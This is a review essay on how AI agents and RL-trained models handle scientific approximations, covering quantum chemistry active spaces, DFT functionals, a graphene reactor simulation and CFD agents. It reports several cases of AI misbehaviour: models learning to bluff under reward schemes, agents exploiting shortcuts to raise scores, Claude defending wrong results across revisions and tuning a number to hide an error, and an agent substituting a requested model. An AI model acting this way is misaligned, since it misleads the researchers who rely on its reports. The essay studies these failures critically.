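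The errors on new mechanisms suggest that the second problem is real. Before training, 31% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to outside problems with these mechanisms matched the standard formula, and answer rewards raised that share by 20 points (11 to 30). Readers are least likely to catch these errors, though part of the rise could reflect improvement, since a model that makes fewer arithmetic errors has proportionally more formula errors left.

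It is unclear how far these findings extend. Ran and colleagues trained only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and kept thinking mode off, and many of the intervals are wide. The test problems used new numbers but the same templates as the training problems. In one case they could trace, every model trained on a template about the buoyancy of cloudy air solved it, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook thunderstorm problem that needs the same correction.

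### Other evidence on answer-only rewards

Most related experiments test a similar skill, noticing that a question can't be answered as posed. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Afterwards the models declined at most 16% of unanswerable questions, and usually almost none, although the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and declining them earned the reward, the three larger models declined 70–99% of unanswerable questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered nearly every unanswerable maths question.

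Answer rewards aren't the only cause. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested an open model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. The stage with verifiable rewards made it decline unanswerable questions less often. But for questions with missing context, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was trained to imitate written answers.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, graded how models respond when a problem lacks a necessary fact. Training on answers alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on a standard maths test from 75% to 93%, while its score for handling missing facts fell from 22.8 to 8.7. For a Llama model, the missing-facts score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. The result also depends on the measure. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, the researchers used a simpler measure, how often the model declined to answer,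 and it did not fall for Qwen3-8B.

Rewarding Qwen3-8B for asking for the missing fact, giving an answer in terms of it, or declining to answer raised its score to 51.7. But the reward also penalised stating an assumption and then answering. That would be a poor rule for science, where stating an assumption often makes an answer possible.

Stated confidence shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between how sure a model said it was and how often it was right. After answer-only training on one set of questions, the gap shrank from 0.53 to 0.37 on that set but grew from 0.40 to 0.46 on other subjects. Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence cut the gap on other subjects to 0.21 without reducing accuracy.

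Training only on correct answers has a mixed effect on how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a small model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. After this training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. It reliably depended more on the reasoning only where accuracy had risen by over 50 points. Reading the working may therefore not show whether a model checked an assumption, because the working may have had little influence on the answer.

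### Paying for the judgement

Rewarding a judgement doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. Ran and colleagues rewarded the verdict and the answer separately, so a model could still declare a formula invalid and then use it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found a similar mismatch in a larger Qwen3 model, even after training that included questions with missing facts. The model noticed that facts were missing in 78% of such questions but declined to answer in only 64%. The researchers nearly removed the mismatch by making the model first state whether the question was answerable, then rewarding it when its final response agreed with that statement. A model could be rewarded in the same way for using the formula it has just judged valid.

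The relative sizes of the rewards can also favour a wrong judgement. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a computer program was correct. "Correct" always earned a reward b, because no test can fully confirm it. "Buggy" earned r, but only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average, so bluffing by answering "correct" earns more whenever b is larger than pr. With p = 0.7 and r = 1, for example, a reward of 0.8 for "correct" favours the bluff.

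None of their runs with pr above b ended with the model bluffing almost every time. But when pr was three times b, two code models raised many false alarms and identified only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

Models that did learn to bluff had not necessarily lost the knowledge, since in ten such models, trained on a logic task, a simple classifier reading their internal activity could still separate true cases from false ones. The weaker validity judgements in the atmospheric experiments might likewise be a failure to report what the model has computed, but Ran and colleagues did not examine their models' internal activity. They could reward correct judgements of both validity and invalidity because they knew which side of the limit each problem was on. In real research nobody has that information, so a reward for judging validity would have to rely on checks that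 cover only some cases.

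## An agent choosing the active space in quantum chemistry

Quantum chemists usually have to choose an approximation before they know whether it suits the molecule, and later checks catch only some mistakes. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) gave an AI agent one of the hardest of these choices, deciding which of a molecule's electrons need a full treatment. A written set of expert rules helped the agent find many more of the states it was looking for, but did not make it more accurate on the states it could already find.

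### One arrangement of electrons, or several

The electrons in a molecule obey the Schrödinger equation. Because electrons repel each other, the equation's solution depends on all their positions at once. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so a table of the solution with only ten points per coordinate would need 10³⁰ entries.

The simplest common approximation, Hartree–Fock, assigns electrons to orbitals that hold up to two each, and accounts only for the average repulsion each electron experiences from the others. Each such assignment is called a configuration. Single-reference methods start from one configuration and add the others as corrections, so they rely on the first being roughly right.

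Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of the electrons instead, which depends on only three coordinates. It would give the exact energy of a molecule's lowest state if chemists knew the exact form of one formula, the exchange-correlation functional. Nobody does, so they choose among many approximate functionals. Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, calls DFT the main workhorse of the field but repeats a long-standing criticism that people use it blindly as a black box.

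Standard functionals normally build the density from a single configuration too, and they share a weakness with single-reference methods. The hydrogen molecule shows it most simply. Let a and b be the orbitals of its two atoms. The lowest molecular orbital is a + b, and Hartree–Fock puts both electrons in it. Leaving out constant factors, that configuration is

(a + b)(a + b) = aa + bb + ab + ba,

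where the first letter gives the location of electron 1 and the second that of electron 2. In aa and bb, both electrons are on the same atom. Hartree–Fock therefore gives a 50% chance of finding both electrons on one atom, however far apart the atoms are. Two separated hydrogen atoms should keep one electron each. To get that, the chemist has to subtract a second configuration, with both electrons in the orbital a − b:

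(a + b)(a + b) − (a − b)(a − b) = 2(ab + ba).

The two configurations now have equal weight, so treating the second as a small correction to the first makes little sense. Lee and Rondinelli list other cases where standard functionals fail for similar reasons, including many excited states, some metal complexes and the paths of light-driven reactions.

Chemists can tell whether one electron configuration is enough to describe a molecule by running a calculation that allows several and checking how many electrons each orbital holds. One is enough if every value is near 2 or 0, but not if some are near 1. In *El Agente Quntur*, Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an agent stretch a nitrogen molecule and record these numbers. At 1.1 ångströms, about the normal bond length, one bonding orbital held 1.94 electrons and its antibonding partner held 0.07. At 2.0 ångströms they held 1.29 and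 0.70, and at 3.0 ångströms they held 1.10 and 0.86.

### How large to make the active space

When several configurations matter, chemists choose a set of electrons and orbitals called an active space. The calculation includes every possible configuration of those electrons in those orbitals, and keeps the other electrons in pairs in the remaining low-energy orbitals. Lee and Rondinelli used this method, which is called CASSCF. A second method, NEVPT2, then adds an approximate correction for what the active space leaves out.

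The computation required rises steeply with the size of the active space. For m electrons, half of each spin, in m orbitals, the number of configurations is the square of the number of ways to choose m/2 orbitals from m. Six orbitals give 400 configurations, ten give 63,504, 14 give 11.8 million and 18 give 2.4 billion. Symmetry reduces these numbers, but large active spaces soon become impractical.

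An active space that is too small leaves out important configurations. An active space of the right size can still contain the wrong orbitals, and the calculation may then converge normally and return a plausible energy for the wrong state. Chemists studying excited states also have to decide how many states to include when the software optimises the orbitals, because the same orbitals are used for all of them. They have traditionally chosen both the active space and the number of states using chemical intuition and published examples.

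### 84 molecules and three levels of information

Lee and Rondinelli gave their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the structures of 84 molecules. The agent chose the active spaces and the states, ran the calculations in the program ORCA and interpreted the output. The researchers compared its results with 558 published transition energies from the QUESTDB database. Each transition energy is the energy needed to raise a molecule to a particular excited state while its atoms stay in place.

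The agent worked with three levels of information:

- in the baseline, the ORCA manual and a database of active spaces from the literature;
- in the second version, the same material plus a "decision ladder", a set of expert rules for diagnosing and repairing calculations;
- in the replication test, everything needed to repeat the published calculations, including their active spaces and choices of states.

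The literature database made the baseline choice easier. The agent found a similar published molecule for 80 of the 84, so it mostly adapted an existing active space. Lee and Rondinelli also told it to disregard anything it remembered from QUESTDB, though an instruction can't guarantee that it did.

The table gives coverage (the share of transitions matched unambiguously to the reference) and the mean absolute error on those transitions. A single excitation moves one electron and a double excitation moves two. A Rydberg excitation moves an electron into a very large, diffuse orbital.

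| Type of excitation | Number | Baseline | With decision ladder | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 356 | 34.8%, 0.384 eV | 46.3%, 0.332 eV | 74.7%, 0.023 eV |
| Double | 30 | 0% | 46.7%, 0.488 eV | 63.3%, 0.019 eV |
| Rydberg | 124 | 4.8%, 0.116 eV | 46.0%, 0.308 eV | 49.2%, 0.021 eV |
| In transition-metal molecules | 48 | 18.8%, 0.393 eV | 20.8%, 0.429 eV | 66.7%, 0.037 eV |
| All | 558 | 24.9%, 0.373 eV | 44.1%, 0.339 eV | 67.7%, 0.023 eV |

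An error of 0.34 eV (electronvolts) would move a predicted absorption from green light, at 540 nanometres, to blue light, at about 470. In the replication test, the typical error was about 15 times smaller, and 201 of the 378 matched energies were within 0.005 eV of the published value. The agent could evidently run these calculations well when someone else had made the choices, so most of the error in the other two versions probably comes from the choices themselves.

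The reference energies come from similar CASSCF and NEVPT2 calculations, not from experiment, so an "error" here is a difference from what other chemists got with the same approximations. If the agent picked a better active space than they did, the resulting difference in energy would still count as an error.

### Rules for wrong states and incomplete spaces

The decision ladder has eight rules in order of priority. The first three deal with crashed jobs and calculations that don't converge, and the last gives the conditions for accepting a result. The four in between require chemical judgement.

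One of these covers calculations that converge to the wrong state. While the software optimises the orbitals, it can gradually move an important orbital out of the active space and replace it with an irrelevant one. The number of orbitals stays the same, so checking only the size of the active space would not reveal the swap. The agent therefore has to check how many electrons each active orbital holds, which atomic orbitals it consists of and which atoms it sits on. If the wrong orbital has got in, the agent swaps the two back, using orbitals from a converged calculation and respecting the molecule's symmetry, and reruns the calculation.

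Another rule covers calculations that converge smoothly even though the active space is incomplete. The agent looks at the active orbital with the fewest electrons. If that orbital's occupation is small but noticeable, other orbitals just outside the space may also matter, so the agent enlarges the space and records how many electrons the new orbitals hold. It decides whether to keep the new orbitals based on the overall pattern, not a fixed threshold. The same rule covers the choice of states. The agent should include states with nearly equal energies, but including too many makes the shared orbitals worse for each state, so beyond a certain point it should run separate calculations.

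Neither rule helps much with Rydberg states, because an orbital's size can't be determined from the number of electrons in it. Under a separate rule, the agent runs a quick preliminary calculation to find candidate states, identifies the diffuse orbitals involved and adds them to the active space.

The agent also has to make four checks before it treats a calculation as sound:

- The energy should generally be lower than the Hartree–Fock energy.
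- The leading configuration shouldn't have nearly all the weight, since the active space would then be adding little.
- The active orbitals should have the intended symmetry and chemical character.
- Orbital numbers from an earlier run need checking again, because the software can reorder the orbitals.

The first check would have been useful in the nitrogen study. One of the methods the agent compared was CASSCF with two electrons in two orbitals. It reported an error of 599 kilocalories per mole for the stretched molecule, against 388 for plain Hartree–Fock. A proper CASSCF calculation of the lowest state can't do that much worse, because its configurations include the Hartree–Fock one. The software had most likely converged to a wrong solution. The agent instead blamed the small active space for leaving out some of the bonding electrons, and Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues accepted this diagnosis.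 The small space can't explain an error so much larger than Hartree–Fock's, even though it is too small to describe a triple bond.

The ladder is only advice, and the agent may overrule it or a published precedent. If it does, it must state what it is overruling and why, support the decision with evidence that can be checked in the same output, and record the decision as an override rather than as established practice. The requirement for checkable evidence is the most valuable. The Columbia engineers argued that their equation overestimated damage, but they would not have met this requirement, because nothing in their output could confirm the claim for such a large piece of foam.

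Each molecule has a log of all decisions, which the agent can add to but not rewrite. An active space copied from the literature needs a citation, and one based on the agent's own reasoning is labeled as such, so readers can find the doubtful choices quickly. The paper doesn't report how often the agent overruled the ladder or how often it was right to, which would be the best evidence on whether the obligations work.

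### Where the improvement came from

The ladder raised the number of matched transitions from 139 to 246. Of the 107 extra transitions, 51 were Rydberg excitations, 41 were single excitations, 14 were double excitations, and one was in a transition-metal molecule. Nearly half the gain therefore came from Rydberg states, for which the ladder has its own procedure. Specific instructions evidently helped, but that is weaker evidence of better judgement in general. Lee and Rondinelli also tested the ladder only on these 84 molecules.

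The improvement in accuracy is less convincing. The overall mean error fell from 0.373 eV for the baseline to 0.339 eV with the ladder, but the two averages cover different transitions. On the 109 transitions that both versions matched, the mean error was higher with the ladder, at 0.268 eV compared with 0.242 eV. The published figures imply that the 30 transitions matched only by the baseline had a mean error of about 0.85 eV. The ladder may have stopped the agent from accepting some of those poor solutions, which would be a real benefit. But the share of matched transitions with errors above 0.5 eV rose slightly, from 15.8% to 18.7%.

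Matching a state doesn't guarantee a good energy, either. For the molecule cyclopentadienone, the mean error was almost 3.8 eV in both versions. An error that large suggests the agent had the wrong state or a badly wrong active space, even though the result passed as verified.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the rules with the effect of making more attempts. The baseline agent ran 131 calculations and settled on about one setup per molecule, while the agent with the ladder ran 576. Telling the baseline agent to keep trying might have produced some of the extra coverage. A version with the same number of attempts but no chemical advice would separate the two effects.

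Even with full instructions, the agent sometimes overlooked a documented detail. The published calculations gave every state equal weight when optimising the orbitals, whereas ORCA divides the weight equally between groups of states, then within each group. With three states in one group and one in another, equal weighting gives each state 25%, while ORCA's method gives the lone state 50% and the others about 17% each. The ladder mentions this difference, but the agent used different weights from the published ones for 56 states, whose mean error was 0.045 eV. It corrected the weights for 22 states, whose mean error was 0.008 eV. A small program that compares the weights before each run would probably fix this more reliably than more written advice.

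Zhang, Lee and colleagues took roughly that approach in *Enabling large language model agents for high-fidelity many-body perturbation theory calculations* (2026), with another demanding family of methods, which describe excited electrons in solids. General-purpose agents averaged 54%, 36% and 19% on three types of workflow, the last of which involves four separate programs. A typical error was a setting in one step that contradicted a setting several steps later. The researchers then supplied expert instructions and software that writes the input files and checks them against each other. With these, every agent they tested, including those built on open-weight models, got full marks in every repeat. Access to the programs' source code alone raised the lowest average only from 19% to 30%.

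In both studies the researchers chose the family of methods in advance, so Lee and Rondinelli's agent never had to decide whether a molecule needed an active space. Many ordinary single excitations may not require one, and a good single-reference method would then avoid the problem of choosing one.

### Agents that choose the functional

The functional is the choice that matters for most everyday calculations. Chemists pair it with a basis set, the standard functions from which the software builds the orbitals. *Benchmarking Basis Sets for Density Functional Theory Thermochemistry Calculations* (2024) points users to the many studies that compare functionals with more accurate calculations, and advises against some popular basis sets. Other guidance depends on the property being calculated. When light moves an electron from one end of a molecule to the other, common functionals such as B3LYP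 often underestimate the energy, so chemists prefer range-separated functionals, which treat electrons differently when they are far apart.

The agent of Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues gave this advice before it studied such a molecule. It pointed out a limit of the standard choice without being asked and recommended two range-separated functionals, but the user chose between them. Their main benchmark doesn't test this choice because each of its 17 tasks specifies the method. The agent scored 90.5 out of 100 on the benchmark, against 61.7 for the general-purpose agent Claude Code with the same underlying model.

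Even so, some choices remained open, and Claude Code made several of them badly. In all five attempts at calculating the acidity of acetic acid, it used the default model of the surrounding water without checking the literature to see whether it was suitable. In another study, the specialised agent found that two water models gave the wrong balance between two forms of a molecule. After users asked it to compare its results with earlier work, it switched to a third model that agreed with experiment to within 1 kilocalorie per mole. Choosing a model this way is sensible when the answer is known, but the agreement is a weak reason to trust the model for a molecule nobody has measured.

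*VASP Agent* (Xia, Zheng et al., 2025) left more of the choice to the agent, which had to find the positions where atoms settle in 40 crystals with defects. The protocol fixed the general type of functional, but the agent could add corrections to it. It added a correction for the repulsion between electrons on the same atom in oxides containing titanium, and one for the weak attraction between layers in layered tellurium compounds. The agent completed all 40 tasks, while fixed workflows, in which a language model chose the settings once and could not revise them, completed between 31 and 36.

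Completing a task doesn't show that the agent chose the right approximation. Xia and colleagues compared the agent's energies with those from a software library's standard settings. The median difference was 5.7 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom but the mean was 62, so a few materials differed a lot. They attribute several of the large differences to the added corrections and call the agent's settings "more appropriate" than the standard ones. This is plausible, especially for the layered compounds, where standard functionals miss much of the attraction between layers, but they don't support it with experiments or a more accurate calculation for those crystals.

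*A Transferable Recommender Approach for Selecting the Best Density Functional Approximations* (2022) shows how to score such a choice. It describes a trained program, not a language model, that picks a functional for each metal complex. On unfamiliar complexes, the program picked one of the five best functionals 62% of the time, with a mean error of 3.0 kilocalories per mole. A tester could grade a language model the same way, by ranking the functionals against a better method and seeing where the model's choice falls.

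Agents can now both choose and design functionals. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) report an agent-designed functional that improves on a leading one by about 9%. They also warn that a model that can find real improvements can also exploit unphysical shortcuts to raise its score, so experts have to build physical constraints into the search.

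Agreement with a human expert is not enough to validate a functional either. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had an agent calculate where carbon monoxide binds most stably on a platinum surface. With a functional called PBE, the agent and a human expert both found that a hollow between three platinum atoms was more stable than a site on top of one atom, by 0.108 eV. With an older functional, LDA, the agent got 0.318 eV and the expert 0.320 eV. Changing the functional therefore shifted the agent's result by 0.21 eV, about 100 times the LDA difference between the agent and the expert.

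Experiments find the molecule on top of a single atom, so the agent and the expert agreed closely on the wrong site. Wang and colleagues also had the agent estimate the uncertainty from a collection of related functionals. The hollow site was still favored, by 0.12 eV with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV. They conclude that functionals of this type are unlikely to match experiment fully. The spread is small because the functionals are similar, and an agent that reported it as the uncertainty in the answer would be badly overconfident. To find an error that all the functionals share, the agent would need a different kind of method or a measurement.

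## A reactor simulation that neglected changes in gas density

Some bad approximations are easier to expose than an error shared by a whole family of functionals, and sometimes one run with a known answer is enough. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a newcomer who had studied electrical engineering, but never fluid mechanics or heat transfer, used AI coding agents to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The agents, GPT-5.4 (later 5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6, used MOOSE, an open-source program for simulations that combine several kinds of physics.

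Neither assistant produced a simulation that reached a solution when asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt. The newcomer then built it in six stages, which worked much better. But without further guidance, both assistants modeled methane's movement through the reactor with an equation that is valid only for a gas of constant density.

### A slow gas that still changes density

The reactor is a tube 60 cm long and 2.54 cm wide, and a furnace keeps the middle 40 cm at 1273 K. Argon and hydrogen with about 0.5% methane enter at 300 K and roughly a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Methane breaks down on a small piece of copper foil in the hot zone and deposits carbon as graphene, while hydrogen etches some of the graphene away.

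At a given pressure, a gas's density is inversely proportional to its absolute temperature. Heating this gas from 300 K to 1273 K therefore divides its density by 1273/300 = 4.24. The same mass has to pass every point of the tube each second, so the gas speeds up by that factor, from 3.45 to 14.6 m/s.

Engineers often treat a gas as incompressible when it moves at less than about 30% of the speed of sound. This gas never exceeds about 4% of the speed of sound, even where it squeezes past the foil. It passes the usual check even though heating changes its density, because the check covers only density changes caused by speed. The Biot number is similarly limited, since it tests only one of the two assumptions behind the single-temperature model.

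GPT's first attempt at the flow used the Boussinesq approximation, which treats density as constant except in the gravity term. This is reasonable for small temperature differences but not for one of 970 K, and replacing it took three more prompts. Claude used a variable density for the flow from the start, but in the next stage it chose an equation for methane that assumes constant density.

### How the wrong term removes methane

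Let ρ be the gas density, u its velocity and Y the mass fraction of methane, meaning methane's share of the gas by mass. The flow carries ρuY kilograms of methane through each square metre per second. A transport equation needs the divergence of this flow, written ∇·, which measures how much more leaves a small region than enters it. The two versions are:

- conservative: ∇·(ρuY)
- incompressible: ∇·(uY)

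If the density is constant, ρ is a common factor and dropping it changes nothing. If it isn't, the two equations disagree.

In a steady flow with no reaction, and ignoring diffusion for now, the conservative version requires ρuY to be constant along the tube. Since ρu is also constant, Y must be too, which is correct because nothing is consuming methane. The incompressible version requires uY to be constant, so when the gas speeds up 4.24 times, Y must fall by the same factor.

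| | Cold inlet | Hot zone |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 300 K | 1273 K |
| Density relative to inlet | 1 | 0.236 |
| Gas speed | 3.45 m/s | 14.6 m/s |
| Methane mass fraction, conservative | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| Methane mass fraction, incompressible | 0.00250 | 0.00059 |

The incompressible equation loses 76% of the methane fraction without any chemistry. The product rule shows why this looks like a reaction:

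∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y(∇·u).

In the full equation, the falling density cancels the last term. The simulation neglects that fall, so the term remains. Where the gas expands, ∇·u is about 100 per second (the speed rises by 11 m/s over roughly 10 cm), so the equation removes methane at a rate of about 100Y per second, like a reaction whose rate is proportional to the amount of methane present. The loss also persists through the hot zone, where the foil is and where one would expect methane to be consumed.

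Chiang and He report a false loss of about 73% but give conflicting explanations for it. According to the main text, the incompressible term produced only a small dip near the foil, from 0.002500 to 0.002483, or 0.7%. The 73% loss appeared in a version that effectively omitted transport by the flow, so diffusion dominated. An appendix attributes the 73% loss to the incompressible term. The calculation above fits the appendix better, because diffusion without a reaction evens out the methane fraction and shouldn't cause such a loss. The incompressible term can evidently cause a loss this large, but it is unclear whether it did in that run.

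Even the small dip would be a serious error. In the corrected simulations, the methane fraction varied by only about 0.01%, so a false loss of 0.7% is around 80 times the real effect.

### A run with the reaction switched off

The test is to switch off all the surface reactions and run the simulation again. Nothing can then consume methane, so the methane mass fraction must be the same everywhere once the run has settled. Any dip is an error, however reasonable the explanation for it. A newcomer can use this limiting case without being able to judge whether a picture of the methane looks right.

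Fixing the error took more work because the MOOSE component that both assistants had chosen doesn't accept a density. One of Claude's workarounds had a mass imbalance of 4.4%. Switching to the components for weakly compressible flow, which track ρY instead of Y, solved the problem. With the reaction off, the difference in methane between inlet and outlet then fell below 0.01%.

Chiang and He recommend this comparison of inlet and outlet as a standard test, and say it would have caught the error in all their conditions. That seems too optimistic, because the gas cools back to 300 K before it leaves the tube. In the simple calculation above, its speed and methane fraction therefore return to their starting values, so the inlet and outlet would match even with three quarters of the methane missing in between. It is safer to look for a dip anywhere in the tube, as in their criterion for Stage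 2.

### Six stages and an inlet speed that nobody checked

The newcomer set a criterion for each stage in advance and moved on only after checking it independently of the assistant.

| Stage | What it adds | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No loss of methane anywhere without a reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
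| 4 | Heating of the flow | Speed rises as much as the density falls |
| 5 | Transport with varying density | Mass conserved within 1%; no methane loss without a reaction |
| 6 | Graphene growth and etching | Coverage between 0 and 1; methane flows balance within 0.3%; switching off the reaction restores the Stage 5 result |

In Stage 3, GPT's model passed the criterion with an inlet speed of 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, because the criterion compares the centre with the inlet and any inlet speed gives the same ratio. The error remained for 13 more prompts, until someone recalculated the speed from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube size. That calculation gives exactly the wrong value at 1273 K, so the mistake was probably to use the furnace temperature for gas that enters cold. Chiang and He call this kind of error silent drift. They use "false summit" for a simulation that converges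 and looks plausible but has the wrong physics.

The Stage 3 criterion also applies only to a round tube, where the speed at the centre is twice the average. The final simulations represent the reactor as a flat two-dimensional slice, where the ratio is 1.5, so a correct model of the empty slice would fail. The paper also lists a Reynolds number of about 45, but a short calculation from the stated flow rates and tube diameter gives about 5. The flow is smooth at either value, so this error does no harm.

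### A wrong result defended over three revisions

The second major failure came in Stage 6, when Claude already had guidance from the literature. The model tracks the coverage θ, the share of the copper that graphene covers. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so deposition slows as the surface fills, while etching speeds up because there is more graphene to remove. In its simplest form,

dθ/dt = R_d(1 − θ) − R_e·θ,

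where R_d and R_e are the rates of deposition and etching. Coverage settles at R_d/(R_d + R_e). In the final model R_d was 19 times R_e, which gives 0.95.

Claude's first version left out both the factor (1 − θ) and the etching. If only the etching were restored, coverage would approach 19, or 1,900% of the surface, unless the program capped it. Putting θ = 1 into the deposition term would have shown that the factor was missing, because deposition has to stop when no bare copper is left.

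The second revision also left out the reaction's effect on the gas, used a fixed methane value instead of the local one to calculate coverage, and gave carbon a molar mass of 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams. In the third, an inverted density formula made the copper 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast, according to Chiang and He.

Claude defended all three versions by saying that the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast fresh gas arrives, was low. When it is low, methane arrives faster than the surface uses it, so the methane fraction barely changes. That is true of this reactor, which made the argument persuasive. But the methane would look just as uniform if the reaction weren't connected to the gas at all, and a low Damköhler number doesn't explain why the copper would fill up in half a second. When the newcomer questioned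 the result, Claude gave a more detailed version of the same argument, then a third version with the same conclusion. GPT also used the argument to explain results that came from errors in density and units.

The third revision kept coverage between 0 and 1 and conserved mass almost perfectly, so the main Stage 6 criteria did not reveal the problem. The missing check was on how long the copper takes to fill, which is roughly the number of surface sites per square metre divided by the initial deposition rate. Chiang and He put this time on the order of 100 seconds, but the values they list for the GPT models give about 880 seconds. Half a second is far too short by either estimate. Chiang and He also expect coverage to follow an S-shaped curve, but in their own equation it rises fastest at the start, when all the copper is bare.

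### What directives from the literature changed

For comparison, the newcomer also worked through the stages with four instructions taken from published research. One was to use ∇·(ρuY) for methane transport. The others covered hydrogen's two roles, the coverage equation and the effect of methane pressure.

| Prompts needed | GPT without | GPT with | Claude without | Claude with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
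| Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The number of prompts in Stage 6 fell by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. Time fell by a smaller percentage, from about 7 hours to 4.2 for the whole project with GPT. The same person worked under every condition, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The directives worked best when phrased as commands. Claude left out hydrogen etching when the literature summary mentioned it only as background. But even a command did not always produce a complete equation. When told to use conservative transport, Claude included the density in the flow term but omitted it from the diffusion term.

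Much like the version of the atmospheric problems that states the correct formula, these instructions identified the equation to use. The results show that the assistants could build the right model once they had that information, but they are much weaker evidence that the assistants could choose the equation themselves.

This is one person's experience with one reactor, using model versions from April and May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The newcomer also classified the failures, and GPT's version changed partway through. The prompt counts and the differences between GPT and Claude are therefore weak evidence of how often such errors occur today. The reaction constants are estimates that nobody has fitted to measured growth. GPT's first deposition constant was about 53 times too small to give visible growth, and Chiang and He describe the larger value as a plausibility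 adjustment. The unphysical correction in a cosmology code is a clearer case of tuning a number to get an expected result.

### Agents for fluid dynamics

Specialised agents for fluid dynamics mostly use OpenFOAM, an open-source simulation program. An important approximation in these simulations is the turbulence model, a set of simplified equations for the effect of eddies too small to simulate. Different turbulence models suit different flows, so choosing one would be a good test. But according to a review, *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), there is still no benchmark that covers the whole process from choosing a method to verifying the final numbers.

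Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) say that the 16 advanced simulation tasks in *CFDLLMBench* require choosing a proper turbulence model, but their sample prompt names both the turbulence model and the solver. A run succeeds if it finishes and its normalised mean squared error against a reference run is at most 10%. Because the error is squared, this allows a typical error of about 32%.

In *PhyNiKCE*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses fixed rules to keep the solver, turbulence model and treatment of compressibility consistent with one another. This raised accuracy from 26% to 51% over 100 runs, but the test again specified the solver and turbulence model, and a run counted as accurate if it matched the specification. One of the specified turbulence models is known to be poor for a wing at a steep angle, and runs that used it could still count as accurate.

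Other developers have restricted the language model's choice of solver or removed it entirely. *AutoFOAM* (2026) uses a fixed table to pick one of seven solvers from properties such as whether the flow is compressible or involves heat. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes decision trees whose criteria include the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound). Such rules should prevent many careless choices, but a rule based on the Mach number alone would select the wrong solver for the graphene reactor.

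Some agents check the physics before they draw a conclusion. The system in *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) had to compare four turbulence models for flow over a step. An AI model that inspects images of the flow found an error in the program that measured where the flow rejoins the wall, so the system withheld its ranking. Two general research agents ranked the turbulence models without experimental data to support the ranking. Withholding was the better decision, although the system had also replaced one of the four requested turbulence models with a variant of another. In a separate test, the image check caught 14 of 16 planted failures and missed two runs that had stopped too early. People scored the main comparison by reading the agents' output, because no automatic method exists for such work.

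A simulation can also finish without producing results that anyone can check. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, give up to 60 points for complete files and records, and the rest for numbers that a separate program can recompute from the raw output and compare with a reference. An agent scored at least 60 on 28 of 30 tasks but earned points for its numbers on only 6. Adding checks during the work raised the number of tasks with those points to 17.

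In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) let a language model run the simulation but leave the decision to accept it to fixed numerical checks. Without the results of those checks, the model accepted 12 of 13 detectable faults. When the checks made the decision, the system accepted none. The two setups also used different prompts, and the agent ran mostly on a small model, so a stronger one might judge better without the checks. In one session, a user asked whether a result depended on the simulation grid. The model refined the grid, found both runs healthy and proposed accepting the result. The system returned "inconclusive" because nobody had specified how much the result could acceptably change between the two grids.

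## Two supervised research projects in theoretical physics

Fixed numerical checks are not enough when a program can produce the right numbers from the wrong physics. Two physicists who had Anthropic's Claude carry out long calculations have described how this happened. In one project, Claude kept an assumption that could not hold and later tuned a number to cover the remaining error. In the other, it took its central formula from a different problem. Both projects still produced useful results.

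### Why galaxy maps blur more in one direction

Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in how galaxies are distributed. Pairs of galaxies are slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart than a little closer or farther, and cosmologists use this distance as a ruler. They usually work with the power spectrum, which gives the strength of clustering at each wavenumber k (a large k means a small scale). In the power spectrum, the preferred distance appears as a series of small wiggles.

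Galaxies have moved since the pattern formed, so the spacing is no longer exact. This damps the wiggles by a factor of roughly e^(−Σ²k²), where Σ measures how far galaxies have typically moved. In a map of true positions, Σ is the same in every direction because the movements have no preferred direction.

Surveys, though, infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, which depends on the galaxy's own motion as well as the expansion of the universe. A galaxy that has drifted a distance s towards us is typically still moving towards us, and that velocity makes it look closer by a further fs, where f is the growth rate of cosmic structure, about 0.7 at the redshift used in this project. A drift of s therefore looks like (1 + f)s along our line of sight but is still s across it.

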